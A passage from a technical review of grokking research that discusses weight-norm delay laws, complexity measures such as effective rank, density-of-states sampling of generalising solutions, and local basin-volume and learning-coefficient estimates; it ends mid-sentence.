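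The learning-rate result is weaker than its R² suggests. When η was reduced by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the mean time to generalise rose by a factor of about 120, from 840 to 100,350 steps. If the norms stayed similar, it should have risen by a factor of only about 20. The linear fit has an intercept of about −10,700 steps and gives negative times at the two largest learning rates. At η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, free shrinkage over 100,000 steps would reduce the squared norm by a factor of about 500 million, so most of the wait must have had another cause.

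The norm ratio also leaves much of the variation in delay unexplained. From p = 53 to p = 127, the predicted delay falls from about 1,680 to 1,000 steps, while the observed delay falls from 2,086 to 585. For p = 97, free shrinkage predicts about 1,600 steps for multiplication and 1,320 for addition, but the observed delays were 3,320 and 950. The formula gives the right order of magnitude here but accounts for little of the difference between the two tasks.

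Truong and colleagues also fitted an exponential decay to the squared norm and found a rate of about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm by about 2ηλ = 0.002 per step, so the measured shrinkage was slower, as expected if the error gradient opposed it. They instead compare their rate with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage by about 40%. Their later paper includes the factor of 2.

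Testing the formula on norms measured after the event has a more basic problem. If the norm falls exponentially, the formula correctly gives the time until any chosen moment, provided $V_{\text{post}}$ is the squared norm at that moment. Agreement therefore mainly confirms that the decay is exponential. The formula can explain generalisation only if $V_{\text{post}}$ can be predicted beforehand.

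Truong and colleagues tried to predict the grokking delay by estimating $V_{\text{post}}$ from the first 50 to 100 steps after memorisation. Over 60 seeds, their predictions had a mean absolute error of 34.6% and were too long in 57 cases. The delays themselves had a standard deviation of about 19% of their mean, so someone who had already seen runs with the same settings could guess the average delay and typically be wrong by about 15%. The formula is more useful where no such runs exist.

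### What happens when the norm cannot fall

In their second paper, from June 2026, Truong and colleagues first checked whether freely trained networks generalise at a predictable norm. On addition modulo 59, the norm at generalisation varied by only 1–2% as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table. But it fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. The norm therefore looks more like a balance point between weight decay and the error gradient than the edge of a fixed region.

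They then prevented the norm from falling. From a point after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights after every step so that the norm stayed at ρ times its usual value at generalisation, $\lVert W\rVert_c$. The network was a two-layer one with learned embeddings. With 16 seeds for each value of ρ, the results for p = 59 were:

| ρ | Median step of generalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
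| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The causal delay law that they fitted to four moduli is

$$\ln T_{\text{grok}} = \alpha\rho + f(p), \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert_c(p)}.$$

The fit uses a separate offset f(p) for each modulus and a single exponent α for all of them. The fitted α is 7.49 (95% interval 7.16 to 7.69), with an R² of 0.996. Raising the held norm 10% above its usual value roughly doubles the time to generalise. The law predicts $T_{\text{grok}}$, which is counted from the start of training, rather than the grokking gap.

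Several controls suggest that the held norm itself caused the change. Rescaling at every step with ρ = 1 caused no delay, so the rescaling operation was not the cause. Rescaling once and then letting the norm move freely changed the time by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

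The exponential form holds over a narrow range. Truong and colleagues fitted the shared law for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, and a finer sweep at p = 59 extended the range to 1.25. At ρ = 1.30, the delay was only about 0.7 times the extrapolated value for p = 59 and 0.4 times for p = 41. For p = 31, the networks didn't generalise within the training budget at ρ = 0.85, perhaps because the norm was too small for the solution.

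The exponent also varies between architectures. It was about 15 in a small attention model without layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations. With layer normalisation, no single norm controlled the delay. On the parity task, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay.

The logarithmic and exponential laws can both hold because they measure different times. The time a norm takes to shrink freely grows with the logarithm of its starting value. At ηλ = 0.001, shrinking from ρ = 1.3 to ρ = 1 takes about 260 steps, and doubling the norm at memorisation adds only about 690. A freely trained network therefore passes quickly through the high norms at which it would learn slowly. A network held at a high norm learns slowly the whole time, and its time to generalise grows exponentially with that norm. The median network held at 1.3 took about 24,000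 steps longer to generalise than the one held at 1.

The usual interpretation of the first law has to change. Its derivation assumes that a network generalises because it enters a low-norm region, but the networks held at a fixed norm generalised at every norm tested, except in the smallest task. At least in these networks, the norm seems to control how fast the general solution develops rather than whether the network can reach it. Theory doesn't yet explain why the exponent is about 7.5.

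For the accessibility hypothesis, this is good causal evidence that one measure of complexity affects the hitting time, but not evidence that low-norm solutions form a separate region that training has to enter.

### Which complexity falls

The norm is an imperfect measure of complexity because a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at any norm. Three other measures are meant to capture how complicated the network's computation is.

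Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, estimate how many different linear functions a network uses. They move in a straight line from one input to another and check how straight the path of the outputs is, using the squared correlation r². Repeating this for all pairs of inputs gives a similarity matrix. They take the absolute values of its eigenvalues, scale them to sum to one and call the result $q_i$. The linear mapping number is then

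$$\text{LMN} = 2^{-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i}.$$

If the inputs form c equal groups, each with its own linear function, and there is no similarity between groups, this number is c. For a purely linear network, it is 1 whatever the weight norm.

The linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation in small networks trained on each of three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and comparing two five-bit strings digit by digit (XOR). It was also more linearly related to the test loss than the weight norm was.

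However, the result depends on the layer. Liu and colleagues measured from the first hidden layer to the output. On modular addition, the number levelled off soon after memorisation when measured from the embedding or the second hidden layer. On XOR, the number rose again for a while after generalisation. The networks generalised on all three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the number also falls in networks that only memorise.

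DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) include such networks in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They measure how small a file the network can be compressed into. They round the weights and replace weight matrices with simpler approximations, keeping the change in training loss below a tolerance. They then compress the result with a standard program, and search for the settings that give the smallest file.

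In transformers that learned modular arithmetic with regularisation, this compressed description length rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. In networks without regularisation, it stayed high, and they never generalised. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, but compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat curve. With rounding alone, the pattern did not show up on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

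DeMoss and colleagues argue that small weights are not necessarily simple, because a network can store information in their fine detail. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 0.001 can hold about 10 bits. Halving its range saves only one bit, while making its precision ten times coarser saves more than three. Weight decay acts on the range and doesn't directly limit the precision. A low description length should also give a better guarantee of generalisation, but none of the networks was compressible enough for the guarantee to be informative.

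The fourth measure, effective rank, describes a single weight matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, $\sigma_i$. The effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \hat\sigma_i\ln\hat\sigma_i\right), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

A matrix that stretches k directions equally and flattens all the others has an effective rank of k.

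### Whether low rank leads or follows

Published findings differ on when the rank falls. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss drops exactly when low rank sets in. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the rank of the embedding falls much later than accuracy rises, with a lag about as long as the grokking time.

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) explain much of this disagreement with a finer measurement. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved the weights every 250 steps. They call the point at which a network first reaches 95% test accuracy the onset. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised the training data by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

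The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset. This held for early and late onsets, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two times. The fall had started about 1,900 steps before the onset, but test accuracy had already reached 10% by then in 28 of the 29 networks. Rank can therefore appear to coincide with generalisation or to follow it, depending on which matrix researchers measure and whether they look at the start, steepest point or end of the fall.

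The effective rank also fell earlier in training, for a reason unrelated to generalisation. Random starting weights spread over all directions, and weight decay had shrunk them to 2% of their original size by step 4,000. This alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured from step 4,000. From then on, the rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in networks that never did.

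They also counted how many directions of each matrix the network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. For most of the matrices, this count had completed half of its fall by 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was around 60%. It fell as the memorising components disappeared. So the number of directions the outputs depend on falls during generalisation, and most of the fall in effective rank comes later.

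To test whether low rank causes generalisation, the team limited the rank of one matrix from the start of training by writing it as a product A·B with a small inner dimension r. Factorising a matrix changes how it learns even when r is large, so they compared the rank-limited networks with factorised networks that had no rank limit.

| Limited matrix | Largest rank | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
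|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input | No limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | No limit | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The mean onset excludes failed runs, so the lower means in the embedding rows aren't evidence of a speed-up. Five seeds per row are also too few for fine comparisons, so the embedding probably doesn't learn better with rank 24 than with rank 32. But there is no sign that low rank makes generalisation happen earlier, and strict rank limits often prevent it.

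In a separate, simpler network without attention (an MLP), factorising the first layer at full rank made it grok seven to eight times sooner. Limiting the rank to 64 or 32 delayed grokking relative to the full-rank factorised network, though it still came earlier than in the ordinary network. Comparing the low-rank networks only with the ordinary one would therefore have made low rank appear to speed up grokking.

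Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their experiment directly tests only a rank limit on one matrix from the start of training, so it doesn't rule out an effect of a gentler preference for low rank that acts later. It does show that a generalising solution can be simple and still hard to reach through simple intermediate networks. The final transformers needed only about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix, yet limiting it to 16 or 24 made training less reliable, perhaps because the network needs the extra directions on the way to the solution.

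### Grokking without the penalty

Under the accessibility hypothesis, a complexity penalty moves the model out of the memorising region. Several results show that grokking can happen without such a penalty. These results challenge different parts of the hypothesis.

A short calculation shows how the linear student in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, by Levi and colleagues, can grok without any penalty. Consider one direction in which the student's weights are still wrong by an amount e. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in this direction in general, but only ν in the training sample. The training error is then $\tfrac12\nu e^2$, the test error is $\tfrac12 e^2$, and gradient flow shrinks e at rate ν. For any small enough tolerance, the test error reaches it later than the training error by

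$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{2\nu}.$$

For ν = 0.01, the delay is about 230, the same as in the two-weight model with a penalty of 0.01. A variance this small is not unusual. With normally distributed inputs, the smallest variance in a large model with 81 weights for every 100 training examples is about 0.01.

Such a model has no memorising solutions that fit the data exactly, because the data determine the rule completely. It is just slow to correct a mistake that hardly affects the training error. This kind of grokking still involves slow movement across a nearly flat part of the landscape, but it doesn't need a penalty, a separate memorising region or a preference for simple solutions. When there are fewer examples than weights, ν is zero in some directions, which is why the regression by Miller and colleagues did need a penalty.

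The MLP that Mehendale and Chopra trained on squared error may be a related case. Its onset came at about step 12,700 without weight decay and about step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. At the default weight decay of 0.01, the norm of its first layer grew from about 158 at the start to 726 at step 20,000, well after generalisation. Training accuracy was still about 98% at step 8,000, so the error gradient had not vanished and could keep moving the weights. Boursier and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. This MLP, which learns to classify by regression, seems to be a counterexample, as does the quadratic task of Kumar and colleagues.

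*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) gives weight decay a different role under cross-entropy loss. After memorising the training data, a network can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its scores without changing its answers. In 32-bit arithmetic with two possible answers, once the right answer's score is 17 higher than the other, the computer adds $e^{-17}$ to 1 and gets exactly 1. The loss and the gradient on the right answer's score are then exactly zero, so training can stall before the network generalises.

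Networks grokked without regularisation when they used a modified softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) that avoids this rounding problem. Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights, and the networks generalised sooner. This may help explain why some networks without weight decay grok and others never do.

If they are right, weight decay sometimes helps by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue, rather than by leading the network to a simpler solution. It could still be true that memorising solutions are easy to reach and that the route to generalising ones is slow. But the benefit of weight decay would not prove that falling complexity drives the movement from one to the other.

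The results in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, by Notsawo and colleagues, are easier to reconcile with the hypothesis. Their penalties favour properties other than a small norm, so the explanation of a slow drift towards simpler solutions still applies, but with a different measure of simplicity.

The delay formula does not, however, carry over to a penalty β|w| on a weight's absolute size. Weight decay shrinks a weight by a fixed fraction per unit of time, while this penalty shrinks it by a fixed amount. A weight that the data don't constrain therefore takes a time of |w|/β to disappear, which is proportional to its size rather than to the logarithm of its size. In the two-weight model with $w_2$ starting at 10, a penalty with β = 0.01 would make the delay about 900 instead of 231.

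Notsawo and colleagues also found that adding layers can lead to grokking without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent in a deep network can itself favour some solutions over others, as it did in the four-weight model with small starting weights. Without an explicit penalty, the loss contains no complexity term to track, so researchers need another way to tell which solutions training favours before they know which ones it reaches.

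## How much of weight space generalises: counting by sampling

One way to tell how much of weight space generalises is to count the solutions. The volume hypothesis is that most of the weights that fit the training data also generalise, so even a procedure with no preference among them will usually end at a generalising solution. If so, grokking seems odd, because a memorising network spends thousands of steps among the rarer kind of solution.

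### Random search on small image tasks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis with a method called guess-and-check. It draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network classifies every training example correctly. It uses no gradients or penalty, so its average test accuracy depends only on volume. With small training sets, it reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

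Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison between guess-and-check and SGD depended on the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, guess-and-check averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD 83.6%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy didn't change much, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive number changes its output scores but not which digit it predicts.

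The large starting weights had held SGD back because they produced large scores. The loss was already tiny once the network classified all 16 images correctly, so training almost stopped. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks SGD finds from a proper initialisation fill only a small part of the fitting volume. Widening the network improved SGD but hardly affected random search, while deepening it made both worse.

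Guess-and-check can't measure how much of weight space generalises for larger training sets. If a network labelled images by coin flip, fitting 16 of them would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. Fitting half of the addition table modulo 67, with 67 possible answers to each of 2,244 pairs, would take about $10^{4098}$ draws if the answers were random. Real networks don't answer at random, but the calculation shows why guess-and-check can't be used to count solutions to a grokking task.

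### Why generalising solutions could be numerous

A short argument shows how good solutions can dominate the fitting volume even when they are extremely rare in weight space. Let q be the probability that random weights compute the right answer for every input. Call a network bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of inputs wrong. A bad network fits n random training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so on average the bad networks that fit fill at most that much of weight space. The correct networks always fit, and they fill q. The bad share of the fitting volume is therefore, on average, at most

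$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{q}.$$

Suppose only one random network in $10^{100}$ computes the rule. With about 4,600 training examples, at least 99% of the networks that fit them, measured by volume in weight space, would still have an error rate of 5% or less. Random search would need impractically many draws to find a network that fits, but the one it found would almost certainly generalise.

For a random half of the addition table modulo 67, the argument is even stronger. A network with test accuracy below 5% gets more than 2,130 of the 4,489 entries wrong. It fits the training half only if all its wrong entries fall in the test half, which has a probability of at most $2^{-2130}$, or about $10^{-641}$. Correct networks outnumber such memorising ones if random weights compute the whole table with a higher probability than that. For example, this would hold if 600 weights had to be right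 to within a tenth of their range and the others made no difference. Whether it holds for modular addition has to be tested by experiment. The argument also requires a random split, so it doesn't cover the symmetric halves that Tian and colleagues used.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for fully connected networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the rule closely enough. If we draw the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from those that fit the data, its error rate is with high probability at most of the order of

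$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that the larger network can reproduce the smaller one in an enormous number of ways. But the bound is too loose for typical grokking experiments. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 500 and D = 2, the numerator is 20,000 before the other factors, and the whole addition table modulo 67 has only 4,489 entries.

### Density of states and Wang–Landau sampling

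To measure these volumes, researchers borrow the density of states from statistical physics. Here g(A, Q) is the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, or their volume if the weights are continuous. For N weights that can each be only 1 or −1, the values of g add up to $2^N$. The entropy is the logarithm of this number or volume,

$$S(A, Q) = \ln g(A, Q),$$

so an entropy difference of 10 means that one kind of network is about 22,000 times as common as the other. In the two-weight model, where 8% of the low-error set generalised, the non-generalising part had the higher entropy by about 2.4.

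Testing the volume hypothesis means setting A to 100% and finding the test accuracy at which g is largest. If g falls steeply on both sides of that accuracy, random search will almost always end close to it.

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates g without trying every setting. It starts with the same estimate for every combination of A and Q, called a cell, and then takes a random walk through weight space:

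1. Propose a small random change, such as flipping the signs of a few weights.
2. Compute the training and test accuracy after the change, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Add one to the visit count of the cell where the walk now is, and add a fixed amount, ln f, to its estimate of ln g.
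5. Once all cells have similar visit counts, reset the counts, halve ln f and continue. Stop when ln f is tiny.

Step 3 favours cells with low estimates, and step 4 makes the walk less likely to enter a cell the more often it has visited it. In an invented example, one cell has 1,000 settings, the other has one, and each proposal picks a setting at random. At first the walk stays almost entirely in the large cell, and that cell's estimate rises. Once the walk finds the single setting, it accepts a move back with probability g(small)/g(large). When the estimated ratio of large to small reaches 1,000, the walk enters the small cell on about one proposal in 1,000 and leaves it equally rarely, so it visits both cells equally often. The estimated entropy difference is therefore ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is correct.

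*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) was an early application of this method to a small network, using points arranged in spirals as data. Among the weight settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy.

### Random and gradient-trained networks as the data grow

Studies before *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) had produced conflicting evidence. Peleg and Hein found that SGD clearly beat random search, but Yang and colleagues sampled the density of states for several tasks and found that it usually peaked at test performance at least as good as that of well-tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first study had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more, so they tested sizes in between.

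They used small convolutional networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. The base version had about 76,000 weights and a wider one had about 152,000. The training sets held 30, 300 or 600 images from two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Several Wang–Landau walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of test accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks, but the slowest case still took 645 hours.

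For the base network, the next table compares the most common test accuracy among fitting networks with the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. The last column is the random network's test errors divided by the trained network's.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
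| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. Across three architectures, two datasets and two versions of gradient training, the advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew in four. It never disappeared, and at 600 images it was between 5 and 14 points.

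A gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100%. For all three architectures trained with full gradient descent, the error ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST but rose on MNIST. The experiment therefore shows that random solutions improve greatly with more data, but not that they would eventually match trained ones.

The density curves also narrowed with more data, so test accuracy varied less among the networks that fit the training data. This is consistent with the argument above that each additional example removes bad networks but leaves the correct ones. However, Pakman and colleagues sampled only a ten-point range of test accuracy around each peak, which they located by trial and error. A separate group of much better networks outside that range would not appear in their curves.

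They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on test data that isn't used in training. They think the volume of good solutions follows from the architecture's bias towards simple functions. If so, volume isn't independent of the first premise of the accessibility hypothesis, that simpler solutions generalise better.

### The density of states during grokking

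None of these image experiments involved a long delay. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) sampled the density of states for a network that does grok, a one-layer transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' network. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* cites their entropy analysis, which appears in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* They trained the transformer on half of the table modulo 67 for each of three operations. With AdamW and a weight decay of 1, it grokked on x + y and, after a longer delay, on x² + y. On x³ + xy² + y it only memorised the training data, as Power and colleagues' network had done modulo 97.

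The weights here are continuous, so Zhang and colleagues replaced random proposals with a simulation of moving particles. Each weight c has a position and a speed, and it accelerates according to

$$\frac{d^2c}{dt^2} = -\frac{\partial S}{\partial c},$$

where S is the current entropy estimate as a function of the log training loss and the test accuracy. The walk thus moves away from levels it has visited often. Friction and random kicks keep the average speed steady. Test accuracy changes in jumps, so they used a smoothed version that has a gradient. They also had to bound the weights, since the volume would otherwise be infinite, and chose bounds for each layer that covered the range training usually reaches.

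The result is a map of entropy with an arbitrary zero, so only differences between its cells are meaningful. On the two tasks with grokking, the weights with the highest entropy at a low training loss generalised well. AdamW took an L-shaped path through the map, in which the loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose at low loss. As accuracy rose, entropy didn't dip and the loss didn't have to rise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no entropy barrier separates memorising from generalising states.

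On x³ + xy² + y, the highest-entropy weights failed to generalise too. This is a useful control because it shows that the method doesn't find a generalising majority on every task.

AdamW's networks generalise much worse than a typical fitting network until they grok, whereas Peleg and Hein's SGD networks generalised better than a typical one in the image experiments. Zhang and colleagues compare AdamW's result with glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an ordered arrangement. In their account, AdamW lowers the training loss so fast that the network gets stuck in an atypical state. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* confirms that the weights then move slowly. In its measurements on x² + y, the distance they moved in 20 epochs fell by about two orders of magnitude in the first 100 epochs.

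Zhang and colleagues also argue that the absence of a barrier rules out a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing, but Bi and colleagues consider the type of transition unresolved.

### An optimiser that seeks high entropy

If slow movement causes the delay, a sampler that explores more widely should avoid it. Zhang and colleagues turned their sampler into an optimiser, WanD, which uses only the training loss. Without weight decay, WanD nearly eliminated grokking on x + y. The weight norm grew to about 175, so WanD did not find a low-norm solution.

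But WanD and AdamW both generalised after about 2,000 steps. WanD must therefore have closed the gap mainly by fitting the training data later, raising $E_1$ rather than lowering $E_2$. The evidence of a speed-up is better on x² + y, where a mixture of WanD and AdamW generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone. However, the proportions of that mixture depended on the current test accuracy, so the method used information about the held-out answers. Zhang and colleagues describe WanD as a proof of concept that is sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation.

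### How far the sampled volumes can be trusted

Choosing the weight bounds is the main difficulty. Doubling a region's width in each of $d$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^d$. The transformer has roughly 200,000 weights, so doubling all the bounds adds about 139,000 to the total entropy. Nearly all the volume inside such bounds has a large weight norm, whereas weight decay pulls training towards a small one. The typical generalising network in the map may therefore be very different from the one AdamW reaches.

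The bounds can also change the fraction of solutions that generalise. In the two-weight model, let $w_2$ be uniform between −B and B instead of normally distributed. The fraction of the low-error set that generalises is then 1/B, which is 50% for B = 2 and 1% for B = 100. With ten irrelevant inputs instead of one, doubling B would reduce the fraction by a factor of about 1,000. For a transformer, nobody can work out this effect by hand, and wider bounds could either raise or lower the fraction.

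Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by fixing the weight norm at 30. On the x + y task, AdamW then stayed close to the highest-entropy curve and showed no grokking. But the sampler didn't reach any strongly memorising states at this norm. The experiment fits their account, but it can't show how common generalising and memorising solutions are at the norms where generalisation is delayed.

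We also can't easily tell whether the sampler ran long enough. Zhang and colleagues stopped when the maps no longer changed substantially, after 60 million steps for x + y, 80 million for x² + y and 20 million for x³ + xy² + y. On the last task, they mention test accuracies of up to about 20%. Yet a network that memorised the whole table would score 100%, and such networks very probably exist. Power and colleagues' larger network memorised 95% of the same kind of table with about 45 weights per example, and Zhang and colleagues' transformer has about as many weights per entry. The sampler probably missed these solutions because they are rare or lie outside the bounds. This doesn't undermine a claim about the most common solutions, but a blank area of the map doesn't prove that no solutions exist there.

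A map without a dip in entropy also doesn't prove that training can get from one side to the other. For example, low-loss networks could form two separate, wide valleys, one with test accuracies from 0 to 60% and the other from 40% to 100%. There would then be plenty of networks at every accuracy, but no low-loss path from 0 to 100%. A map with only two coordinates would add the valleys together and show no dip. In this case AdamW's path does make the crossing, so the evidence against a barrier comes from the training run as well as the entropy.

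The sampling covers one architecture, one modulus and one fixed split of the table, so it gives moderate support to the claim that generalising solutions outnumber non-generalising ones on the two tasks that grok. If so, low accessibility can't mean that generalising solutions make up a small share of the low-error set, and the delay must come from where training enters that set and how slowly it moves afterwards. Volume may still help to predict whether a network ever generalises, since the only task on which the transformer failed to generalise was also the only one on which typical solutions failed. But volume doesn't explain why x² + y takes longer than x + y.

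This also weakens Miller and colleagues' explanation of concealment, which is that extra input dimensions delay generalisation by making memorising solutions relatively more numerous. The explanation could still hold for tasks with many irrelevant inputs, even if it is false for plain modular arithmetic. Sampling the density of states of one network with 0, 10 and 20 added dimensions would test it directly. If it is right, each addition should raise the entropy of memorising solutions relative to generalising ones.

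## The size of the region around a trained network

Sampling the density of states covers all of weight space at once, while local measures show how far the weights of one trained network can move before the loss rises noticeably. Local measures take little enough compute to repeat at many points of a training run. Two of them seem to conflict on grokking. One suggests that the region around the network gets smaller as the network generalises. The other suggests that the network moves into a region with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC), which normally goes with more volume.

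### Measuring a region with rays

To find a Monte Carlo basin volume, start at the trained weights θ*, pick a random direction u and move in a straight line until the loss passes a threshold. Call the distance r(u). In two dimensions, a thin wedge of length r has an area proportional to r². In n dimensions the volume is proportional to rⁿ, so

$$V = V_{\text{ball}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^n\big],$$

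where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The result covers only the points that a straight line from θ* can reach without crossing the threshold on the way.

The power n makes the average very hard to estimate. With 10,000 weights, a ray that is 1% longer than another counts about $10^{43}$ times as much, so the longest ray determines nearly the whole result.

More rays don't solve the problem. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from the centre along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction contains a little of every axis, and the short axes limit the ray:

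$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1^2}+\frac{1}{10^2}\right), \qquad r\approx 1.41.$$

A typical ray therefore gives a volume about $10^{352}$ times too small. The average over infinitely many rays would be correct, but the rays that make it correct are so rare that no feasible sample will contain one.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reduces this error by sending more rays in the flatter directions and correcting for the uneven sampling. The running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight helps identify the flat directions with little extra computation. The estimator is right on average and never negative, so the probability that an estimate is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. The larger of two estimates for the same network is therefore almost always the better one,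 which makes it easy to check whether a change to the sampling helps.

They also defined the region differently, as the weights that give outputs close to the trained network's, with a KL divergence below 0.01. They measured its size as the probability that random starting weights lie in it, because its ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every test image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the outputs. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

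In one experiment, Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the training images but do badly on a separate set. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but the order reversed around step 30,000, when it began to overfit, and it ended with the smaller volume. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, although both volumes mostly fell during training. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

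### The local learning coefficient

The LLC describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near θ* whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. For small ε,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the LLC (here λ is not the strength of weight decay), c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor drops out.

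For a single weight w with loss w², the loss stays within the tolerance ε when |w| is at most √ε. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and λ = 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss has λ = 0. With d weights that each add their own quadratic term to the loss, the exponents add up to d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights.

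The logarithmic factor appears when valleys cross. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$ and both weights lie between −1 and 1, the volume is $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)$, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The LLC leaves out the constant c, so losses of w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, even though the interval for 100w² is a tenth as long. The LLC can also be the same for memorising and generalising solutions. In the two-weight model from earlier, only $w_1$ affects the training error, so λ is 1/2 at both the memorising solution (1, 10) and the true rule (1, 0).

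The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose data don't determine a unique set of weights. It applies to a Bayesian learner, which draws its weights from the posterior distribution. With n training examples, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is approximately

$$nL(\theta^*) + \lambda\ln n,$$

where L is the average loss per example. Between two regions that fit equally well, the one with the lower LLC eventually wins as n grows. If the LLCs differ by 10 and n = 1,000, it wins by a factor of $10^{30}$, ignoring the constants.

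### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Researchers estimate the LLC from the average loss of nearby weights. A sampler starts at the trained network and takes gradient steps with added noise. If it runs long enough, it visits weights with a probability density proportional to

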